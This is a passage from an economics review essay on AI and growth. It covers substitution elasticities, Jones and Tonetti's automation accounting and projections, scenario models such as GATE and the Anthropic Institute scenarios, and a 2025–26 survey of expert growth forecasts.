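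Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on American factories instead and found a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. They compared plants in high-wage and low-wage areas, then added the effect of customers switching between plants that use more labour and plants that use less. Their estimate depends on the assumption that local wages differ for reasons unrelated to the technology of local plants. If firms with labour-saving methods tend to locate in high-wage areas, the estimate of σ will be too high.

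Young (2025) puts σ at 0.4 to 0.5. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 3,000 estimates and found an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two common weaknesses of method. The correction involves judgement about which methods are best, but the factory data also point to a lower σ.

So σ between capital and labour is probably below 1, and Jones and Tonetti's argument about moving tasks between people and machines implies that σ between tasks is lower still. This evidence all comes from machines that needed people to run them. A machine that could do a worker's whole job would be a new kind of capital, and past wage changes don't show how readily firms would use it in place of workers.

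### Researchers and computing power

AI research combines researchers with computing power for experiments. If more AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, research can speed up even if the number of chips is fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing power from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

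The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, depends on how computing power is measured. When it is measured in raw operations, σ is 2.58, so researchers and computing power replace each other easily. When it is measured in experiments the size of a leading model, σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

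The same records can produce both results. Suppose the price of an operation halves while wages stay the same, but training a leading model now takes ten times as many operations. Operations have become cheaper relative to researchers, while a full-size experiment has become five times as expensive. Suppose also that the company now spends a larger share of its research budget on computing. If computing is measured in operations, the company bought enough more of it to raise its share of spending even though the price fell, which implies a σ above 1. If computing is measured in experiments, its share of spending rose as it became more expensive, which implies a σ below 1.

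Both regressions assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research they want to do. They also take wages and chip prices as given, although a handful of companies competing for the same few researchers surely push up wages. The data are rough, because most wage figures for recent years come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

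The data on research computing are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because the ratio sets the number of full-size experiments.

The second regression models computing power per employee while holding training compute constant. Research computing is always a third of training compute in these data, so only the number of employees can vary. A σ near zero then means that companies with similar training runs did not employ noticeably fewer people when wages were high relative to chip prices. This could be because research needs computing power and employees in fixed proportions, or because companies were hiring as fast as new funding allowed.

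The first estimate is no more reliable. Companies bought far more computing power partly because they discovered that bigger models worked better, and they would have bought some of it even if chips had not become cheaper. The regression treats the whole increase as a response to price, which raises the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw operations were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should have left σ unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero.

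If σ is above 1, a software explosion depends on whether r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, it also requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Yearly records of how much computing power even one large company used for experiments would be better evidence than either regression.

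## Growth accounting for past automation and its projection forward

Standard growth accounting divides past growth between extra inputs and total factor productivity (TFP), without recording which tasks machines took over. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of US TFP growth came from automation, then use the same model to project how further automation might affect growth.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed considerably between drafts. Unless otherwise dated, the figures below come from the draft of 29 March 2026, which includes the warning that "the numbers may change". A newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November. Between the two versions, Charles Jones took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic from 30 June, according to a note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*,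 a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economic future.

### Where the gains come from

In the model, production requires many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, so tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from improving the others. Productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or for a reason that affects all tasks, such as better products.

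Automating a task adds nothing to TFP at the moment it happens. Suppose a clerk does a job for $100, and the price of a machine that does the same job falls from $150 to $100. The firm switches when the two prices are equal, so it saves nothing that day. It gains later, when the machine's price falls to $50 while the clerk would still have cost about $100.

The share of growth credited to automation therefore depends on how long one keeps counting after the switch. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms account for very little growth if Apple counts as new only in its first year, but for nearly all of it if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

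Their accounting equation is

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from other sources. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. This lead adds to growth only in proportion to capital's share, because machines do only some of the work.

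### Measuring automation since 1950

Official statistics don't report the baseline or the machines' lead, so Jones and Tonetti infer both from the movement of displaced workers to the remaining tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, this movement raises each worker's effective contribution by x/(1 − σ) a year.

In US private business from 1950 to 2023, that contribution (output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income) grew by 2.3% a year. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the movement of workers accounts for 2.4 percentage points, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

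A baseline near zero is somewhat plausible because the official figures already exclude the effect of more education, and a graduate without a computer probably writes an essay about as fast as a graduate did in 1950. A worsening allocation of resources could also have offset some real improvement.

The calculation assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that people keep. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. People are slow at long calculations, for example, so this work once took a lot of labour, and machines took it over early. The 3.6 points is a minimum if the assumption is right. But if firms mostly automated tasks that needed few workers, then fewer people moved, the true baseline was higher, and the machines' lead was smaller.

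The automation rate is the least reliable number. No historical record shows which tasks machines did, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. It listed at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimated how far firms had automated each task in different years. The simple average for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

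Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the March draft gives no margins of error for it. The list also includes only tasks that existed in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor guided by satellite still tills the soil. That works well for farming, but if people have taken up kinds of work that did not exist in 1950, machines' share of all tasks has risen more slowly than their share of the listed tasks. The average also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Splitting management into ten tasks instead of two would lower the automated share without any change in the economy.

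### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure what automation contributed over the whole period, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Machines would still have improved, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Because σ is below 1, the share of spending that went to those tasks would have shrunk, and capital's share of income would have fallen close to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. With so small a share, even very fast improvement in machines would have added little to growth. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage points lower each year, an 87% reduction.

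The exercise assumes that machines would have improved just as fast even if firms couldn't put them to new uses. But firms would surely have spent less on better machines in that case, and might have spent more on helping people work better. In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti gave a more modest estimate, attributing "around half" of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

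The table shows how the results vary by sector and assumption. Automation stops in 1950 for private business and agriculture, and in 1987 for the other sectors. The first four columns of figures give the machines' minimum lead in percentage points per year.

| Sector | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | TFP growth lost by freezing automation (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
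| Private business | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Computers | 6.9 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 6.5 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Software | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 | 50% |

The main finding holds when σ changes, but the size of the effect varies. For private business, freezing automation would have reduced TFP growth by 57% if σ is 0.1 and by 134% if it is 0.5. A reduction above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

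Halving the automation rate weakens the result much more. The machines' minimum lead in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. The March draft doesn't give the growth lost in this case, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. Capital's share is at most 42%, so a lead of 0.1 points adds no more than about 0.04 points to annual growth, a few per cent of the total. These are minimums, so automation could still have contributed a lot, but the data would no longer show that it did.

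An error that large is quite possible. Halving the rate lowers the share of tasks that machines did in 2023 from 81% to about 64%. Two careful historians could easily disagree by that much about how far firms have automated tasks like bookkeeping or supervising a shop. In Jones and Tonetti's slides of 9 January, which set σ at 0.5, the same halving still left 45% of growth lost. The March draft's lower σ makes the result more fragile.

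They have probably lowered σ again since then. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) reports their newer result that output would immediately fall by 68% if tasks worth 1% of output became ten times less productive, but would rise by less than 1% if those tasks became ten times more productive. The CES formula gives a fall of 68% when σ is 0.2, but only 39% when σ is 0.3. Bayesian Investor also attributes a σ of 0.2 to them. With σ at 0.2 and the same automation rate, the loss from freezing automation would be between 57% and 87%.

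### How growth can stay steady during automation

Aghion and colleagues simulated steady growth during continuing automation, but without letting existing machines improve. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Benjamin Jones and Liu, 2024) includes both automation of new tasks and improvements to existing machines. Automating new tasks raises capital's share of income, while making machines better at old tasks lowers it when σ is below 1. If the two effects balance, capital's share stays constant and the economy grows at a steady rate, even though all technical progress takes place in machines.

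This account of automation addresses an old difficulty in growth theory. Hirofumi Uzawa's theorem implies that, outside the Cobb-Douglas case, steady growth requires technical progress to act like an increase in the number of workers. Better machines seem to act like an increase in capital instead. But automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as having more of them. It also spreads machines over more tasks, which offsets their improvement. Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business fit this pattern, with the effective contribution of a unit of capital falling by 1.0% a year and that of a worker rising by 2.3%.

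The two studies differ on how much machines have improved. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Liu found that in manufacturing, machines' productivity at a given task has hardly grown since 1960. Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at least 3.2 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector they examined. Benjamin Jones and Liu inferred the automated share from industry data by assuming that more automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti allowed for other sources but took the automated share from ChatGPT. Without direct records of whether people or machines did each task, it is hard to tell which study is more accurate.

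A stable capital share is weak evidence that growth will stay steady. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, capital's share stays close to 37% while growth accelerates, because machines take over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate.

### Running the model forward

For the projection, Jones and Tonetti let research determine how fast machines improve. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, which produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research to the same degree. Ideas also get harder to find, with the parameter β set at 3.

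They fit the model to the automated shares from 1950 to 2023 and set the rate at which people improve "via introspection" at 0.5% a year. They can't infer from history how hard the last tasks will be to automate, so they again consider three cases: full automation, permanent weak links (here 3% of tasks instead of 5%), and a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The third case is their baseline.

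They then calibrate the model in two ways, using the machines' lead in private business and the much larger one in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial automation rate | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
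| Long run, in the baseline | about 19% a year | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with constant growth. The paths with full and incomplete automation look the same for about 75 years and separate only when the economy gets close to automating the last tasks.

The long-run outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how much output per person eventually rises when total output, and therefore research spending, rises by 1%:

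Φ = [0.5 + m × s/(1 − s)] / β

Here m is the percentage by which machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and 0.5 is the same figure for people. Capital's long-run share, s, is about 36%. Better machines raise output in proportion to s, and dividing by 1 − s accounts for the extra machines that a richer economy can build. Φ is 0.95 using the value of m for private business (4.13) and 2.06 using the value for computers (9.96).

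If Φ is above 1, growth rises without limit. If Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, that rate is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach it.

Long-run growth in this model is extremely sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.90 instead of 0.95, long-run growth would be 9% a year. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for estimating Φ from the automation rate. Halving that rate while keeping their other numbers lowers Φ to about 0.57, and long-run growth would then be 1.3% a year, less than today's.

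The drafts show the same sensitivity. In January, Φ was 1.40, so even the calibration to past patterns ended in a growth explosion. The forecast for 2060 has changed much less. Projected income for that year was 19% above the old trend in the January slides, 13% above in the March draft and 15% above in Jones's slides of 1 May. If past patterns continue, the model is much more informative about the next few decades than about the century after that.

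### Why the explosion takes forty years

The computer calibration has a Φ far above 1, which might suggest that growth would explode quickly. Jones and Tonetti check this with the same shortcut used to calculate the years left until infinite output for Roodman's curve, replacing B with Φ − 1.

With Φ at 2.06 and initial growth at 4.2%, the answer is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. Starting from 2020, the date would be around 2043. In the full simulation, the date is just before 2060.

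The shortcut describes the economy with a single quantity, so every gain feeds back at once. The full model has separate stocks of machines and ideas, which take time to build up. When output speeds up, the stock of machines lags behind because most of it dates from years when the economy was smaller. The stock of ideas lags behind research spending for the same reason. Φ describes the strength of the feedback after these stocks have caught up, which they never quite do while growth is accelerating. People also do about a fifth of tasks at the start, and Jones and Tonetti stress that machines take about forty years to remove those weak links.

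This calibration has the whole economy growing by 4.2% in 2020 and by more than 6% in 2030, but actual US growth has stayed near 2%, so its dates are already wrong. In his May slides, Jones calls the scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and makes it faster, with initial growth of 4.7%. The scenario is best read as an estimate of how long an explosion would take once machines everywhere began to improve like computers. If that began in 2030, income would become infinite in the late 2060s.

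### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

The historical record is more useful for judging how much bottlenecks matter than for predicting how fast AI will remove them. A low σ reflects how much different kinds of work depend on one another, which a new kind of machine doesn't necessarily change. The automation rate, however, depends directly on what machines can do.

Bayesian Investor argues that AI has broken the old trend because its learning carries over from one task to another. Engineers had to design most earlier machines for a particular job, so each new task required new invention. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks the remaining weak links will be things like energy. The evidence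 for this early date is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which may not carry over to physical ones. But the argument undermines a forecast based on a steady 1.7% a year even if the date is somewhat off.

Jones and Tonetti regard their two calibrations as extremes, but AI could automate work faster than the computer calibration assumes. Its initial automation rate of 4% a year would halve the human share of tasks in about 17 years. If AI took over half of the remaining human tasks in five years, the rate would be about 14% a year. The computer industry's record also mostly shows how quickly people learned to make better computers, not how quickly computers take over work in hospitals or on building sites.

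Abrupt automation would also be an exception to the rule that switching to a machine brings no immediate gain. That rule holds when machines become cheaper gradually and firms switch as soon as the costs are equal. If an AI system that could do a $100 job for $10 appeared suddenly, a firm would immediately save $90 by switching. Many such switches at once would raise output quickly, even before the machines improved any further.

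On the other hand, a machine that can do a task in a demonstration may take a long time to be used everywhere. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005 and are still spreading more than twenty years later. The last tasks could take even longer to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data and can eventually take over the whole economy, but the human share of tasks shrinks according to a power law. Under one such law, if that share took ten years to halve, the next halving would take twenty years and the one after that forty. Growth in the model can still become explosive once people invest in more machines, while wages stagnate in the long run.

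## Simulations of growth under AI scenarios

Jones and Tonetti base their projections on how quickly machines took over work in the past. Other economists make assumptions about AI and calculate what would happen to the economy. Their results range from an unnoticeable gain to infinite output in a little over a decade.

### Multiplying tasks by cost savings

The simplest calculation needs only four numbers:

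gain in TFP = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour's share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, and the profitable share is the fraction of those tasks that firms would gain by automating. AI saves only the labour costs of a task, so the formula also multiplies by labour's share of the total cost. Daron Acemoglu used this formula in a 2024 paper, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel have also used it. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

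| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

With Acemoglu's inputs, AI makes 4.6% of the economy's tasks about 14% cheaper, which raises productivity by 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input, and together these make their estimate ten times as large. The share of tasks exposed to AI matters most, since raising it from 20% to 60% triples the result by itself.

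Both calculations describe the AI of 2024 and measure a level effect. Their yearly figures are ten-year totals spread evenly over the decade, and the formula doesn't imply that the gains continue afterwards.

The formula is also a poor guide to very large changes. If AI did every task at Aghion and Bunel's cost saving, the formula would give a TFP gain of 23% over ten years, about 2 percentage points a year. An economy in which machines do everything could grow much faster than that, because people could keep building more of them. The formula leaves out this extra investment and any effect of AI on research.

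### Full automation in 20 years or 5

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy that eventually reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines being able to do every task that people can do. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, from very little for adding up figures in a spreadsheet to a lot for walking over uneven ground. In the simulations, the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially, so the speed of automation depends on how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty.

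If there are always harder tasks left, machines may take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, this fraction (x) is 1% and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. The formula from the section on bottlenecks, x/(1 − σ), then gives growth of 2% a year, which matches the simulation.

The brain's computing power is finite, so human tasks may have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines would be able to perform all of them by a definite date. Korinek and Suh set this date 20 years ahead in one scenario and 5 years ahead in another, the ends of a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In their simulations, growth settles at 18% a year after full automation.

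That 18% growth rate depends on how much people invest, and the date of full automation doesn't affect it. It follows the earlier formula for an economy in which machines do every task, sA − δ. In the simulation, each unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year (A), 10% of capital wears out each year (δ), and a household that plans perfectly for the future invests 56% of output (s). If it invested only 25%, roughly the share at the start of the simulation, growth would be 2.5% a year. Capital earns a high return after full automation, which gives people a reason to save more, but more than doubling the investment rate is a strong assumption.

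Wages collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years because automation outpaces the building of machines. So few tasks still need people that some workers have to do work that machines can also do, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start rising again around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again.

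Two extensions lead to opposite outcomes. In one, 10% of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources, and growth eventually stops even in the business-as-usual scenario because technology improves only through automation. If TFP also grew by 1.3% a year, fully automated production with the same resource share would grow by 13% a year in the long run. In the other extension, machines also take over research, and output becomes infinite shortly after the tenth year. Korinek and Suh think fixed resources and automated research are both likely to matter, but they did not combine them in one model.

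### Investment, computing and automation in one loop

Korinek and Suh choose the date of full automation in advance. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), it depends on how much the world invests in AI. The model is a loop:

1. The world spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs improve only the chips people buy afterwards.
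2. Some of the computing power goes into training AI. Larger training runs produce AI that can do a larger share of tasks.
3. The rest runs the trained AI as "digital workers", which do the automated tasks alongside people.
4. The digital workers raise output, and the world invests part of the increase in more chips and research.

The second step assumes that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training automates the same number of additional tasks. If automation starts at 10^31 operations, adjusted for better software, and is complete at 10^36, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the tasks. Letting AI work longer on a problem can partly replace training. In one of the paper's examples, using a hundred times as much computing power to run a model has the same effect as using ten times as much to train it.

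The model includes several features that limit growth: tasks are poor substitutes for one another, rapid expansion makes chips and other capital more expensive, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. Growth still becomes extremely fast. World output grows by 23% in 2027 in the default run, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical review. 2027 is about to begin, and the world economy is growing at only about 3% a year.

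The default run is so far off partly because of the investment it assumes. In the model, a single planner, rather than competing companies, chooses how much to invest. The planner aims to give people the most valuable consumption over time and knows in advance what AI will be able to do. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate data centre project. Real companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and can't be sure their investments will pay off.

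Users can make the planner undervalue research or doubt that full automation is possible. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, growth can still be explosive when the planner is unsure how much work AI can automate, with more than a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI.

Some of the effects that *GATE* lists as omitted would make growth faster. The model holds TFP outside AI constant, and AI doesn't speed up research in fields such as medicine or materials. Including those effects would often make growth hyperbolic, which leads to infinite consumption, and the method that finds the planner's best choice can't easily handle that.

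Other omissions make growth too fast. The model ignores shortages of training data. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model also lets AI replace people at every task without a body, when many tasks would require robots. Delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond roughly 10^28 to 10^31 operations.

Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks to slow the model's growth could force it to give a particular answer. That concern is reasonable for bottlenecks chosen for their effect on the result, but the cost of robots belongs in the model whatever it does to growth. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI recommends using it for broad patterns, because its numbers are much less reliable. The program can also fail to find the planner's best choice, so users should check whether a small change in the settings greatly changes the result.

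### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period up to the start of 2030. It extends the formula Acemoglu used to include investment, unemployment and research. In its model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of US workers. As in Korinek and Suh's model, σ is 0.5.

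| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
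| TFP above the no-AI path in 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Output above the no-AI path in 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Output growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output rises much more than TFP because the capital stock also grows, ending up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. The size of that increase depends on how easily investors can supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%, which they say is more than historical saving rates would suggest for such a short period. They chose a high figure because investors around the world finance computing equipment, and builders can install it within a year or two. If supply rose by 1% instead of 3%, output would be 21% above the no-AI path instead of 32%.

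The extreme scenario also requires AI to spread very rapidly. The paper's figures imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of human tasks in mid-2026, so its share has to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. In the final year, it rises from about 17% to 30%. Machines take over about 14% of the remaining human tasks that year, roughly eight times the average pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate since 1950.

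The 15% growth rate describes one point in this transition. AI can't do physical work in the model. With σ at 0.5, that work would increasingly hold back output, so growth would eventually slow unless robots took over the physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

In the model, AI adds little to the stock of ideas by 2030. Research receives a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so when output is 32% higher, research spending is too. With ideas getting harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but by 2030 it is only 0.6% higher. Better ideas also don't speed up automation, because users set its pace as an input. If AI improves itself, users have to include the effect in the inputs beforehand.

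Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low. In Davidson and colleagues' model, which Korinek also worked on, the equations give infinite values within six years of AI taking over software research. The two results differ so much mainly because Davidson and colleagues let better AI speed up AI research.

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. The model leaves out the weak spending that Moll and Imas warned about, which could make output and employment lower than the table shows.

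Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect of AI's abilities and use, then ran the answers through the model. In the median result, output in 2030 was 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for this calculation.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Anthropic would benefit if investors came to expect growth of 15%, although a forecast of 12% unemployment is poor publicity. Readers can change the inputs in an online tool, so any bias would matter most in the choice of the three highlighted scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the outside economists who commented on a draft thought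 the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects that are already visible.

### Why the results differ

| Model or scenario | Horizon | Share of tasks AI takes on | σ | Is research automated? | Resulting growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | 4.6% | Not used | No | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth |
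| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | 30% | Not used | No | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Open-ended | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | 0.5 | No | 2% |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | 5 or 20 years to full automation | 100% | 0.5 | No | 18% in the long run |
| *GATE*, default run | Open-ended | Eventually 100% | Below 1 | No, but higher output pays for more AI research | 23% in 2027 |
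| Korinek and colleagues, modest | To 2030 | 4% | 0.5 | Only through higher output | 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | To 2030 | 12% | 0.5 | Only through higher output | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | To 2030 | 30% | 0.5 | Only through higher output | 15.4% |

The results differ mostly because the share of tasks that AI takes on differs. That share is 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate and 4% in the modest scenario, and the total gain in TFP is almost the same in both, about 0.7%.

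Under the Anthropic Institute paper's equations, output in the extreme scenario would be about 43% above the no-AI path if all displaced workers found new jobs immediately. Cutting AI's share of tasks from 30% to 4%, with everything else unchanged, reduces that gain to about 4.5%. Using the modest scenario's productivity gain per task instead reduces it only to about 31%, and using the modest scenario's figures for replaced workers and new tasks instead reduces it to about 24%.

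The growth rate depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent. AI takes on about 30% of tasks in both the extreme scenario and Aghion and Bunel's inputs. But Aghion and Bunel spread the change over ten years, assume a smaller saving on each task, and leave out the extra machines people would build.

Korinek and Suh's scenarios and the Anthropic Institute's all set the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.5, so σ can't explain the differences between the two sets. Automating research makes little difference by 2030 in the Anthropic Institute paper, but over a longer period it can turn fast growth into explosive growth, as it does in Korinek and Suh's extension.

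These models can't settle how fast AI will take over work, because most of them take that pace as an input. Even in *GATE*, where the pace depends on investment, users have to specify how much computing power full automation would require, and nobody knows that number.

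## Forecasts by experts, bets and interest rates

Forecasters can weigh considerations that are hard to model, such as politics and the habits of firms. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked several kinds of informed people what they expected for the US economy (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

### What economists and AI experts expect

The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, and most of them finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most of the published results combine the two AI groups as "AI experts".

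Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI assists people. It handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI collaborates with people. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
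- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms didn't need to be using it yet. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

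The table shows each group's median forecast for average yearly growth in US output over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. The ranges in the last column run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | Overall, to 2030 | Overall, to 2050 | If AI progress is rapid, to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid, to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
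| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Growth of 2.5% is close to the recent average but higher than most institutions expected. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%. In the economists' forecasts for 2050, rapid progress adds another percentage point to growth, which would make the economy 25% larger by then than it would otherwise be.

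That is a small effect for machines that outperform people at most tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation leads to growth of 18% a year. Economists mostly attributed their low figures to slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption easily explains a low figure for 2030, but it explains 3.5% in the late 2040s only if AI that is already as cheap as a worker spreads about as slowly as electric motors did.

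According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. But no economy has had machines like those in the rapid scenario either, so past growth is a better guide to the slow scenario than to the rapid one.

### How representative the forecasts are

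Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the "well-known" group, which the researchers drew partly from Nobel Prize winners. The economists who took part were younger and had published less than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the main results, but it couldn't correct for opinions about AI, which may have influenced who was willing to spend about eight hours on the questions. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates.

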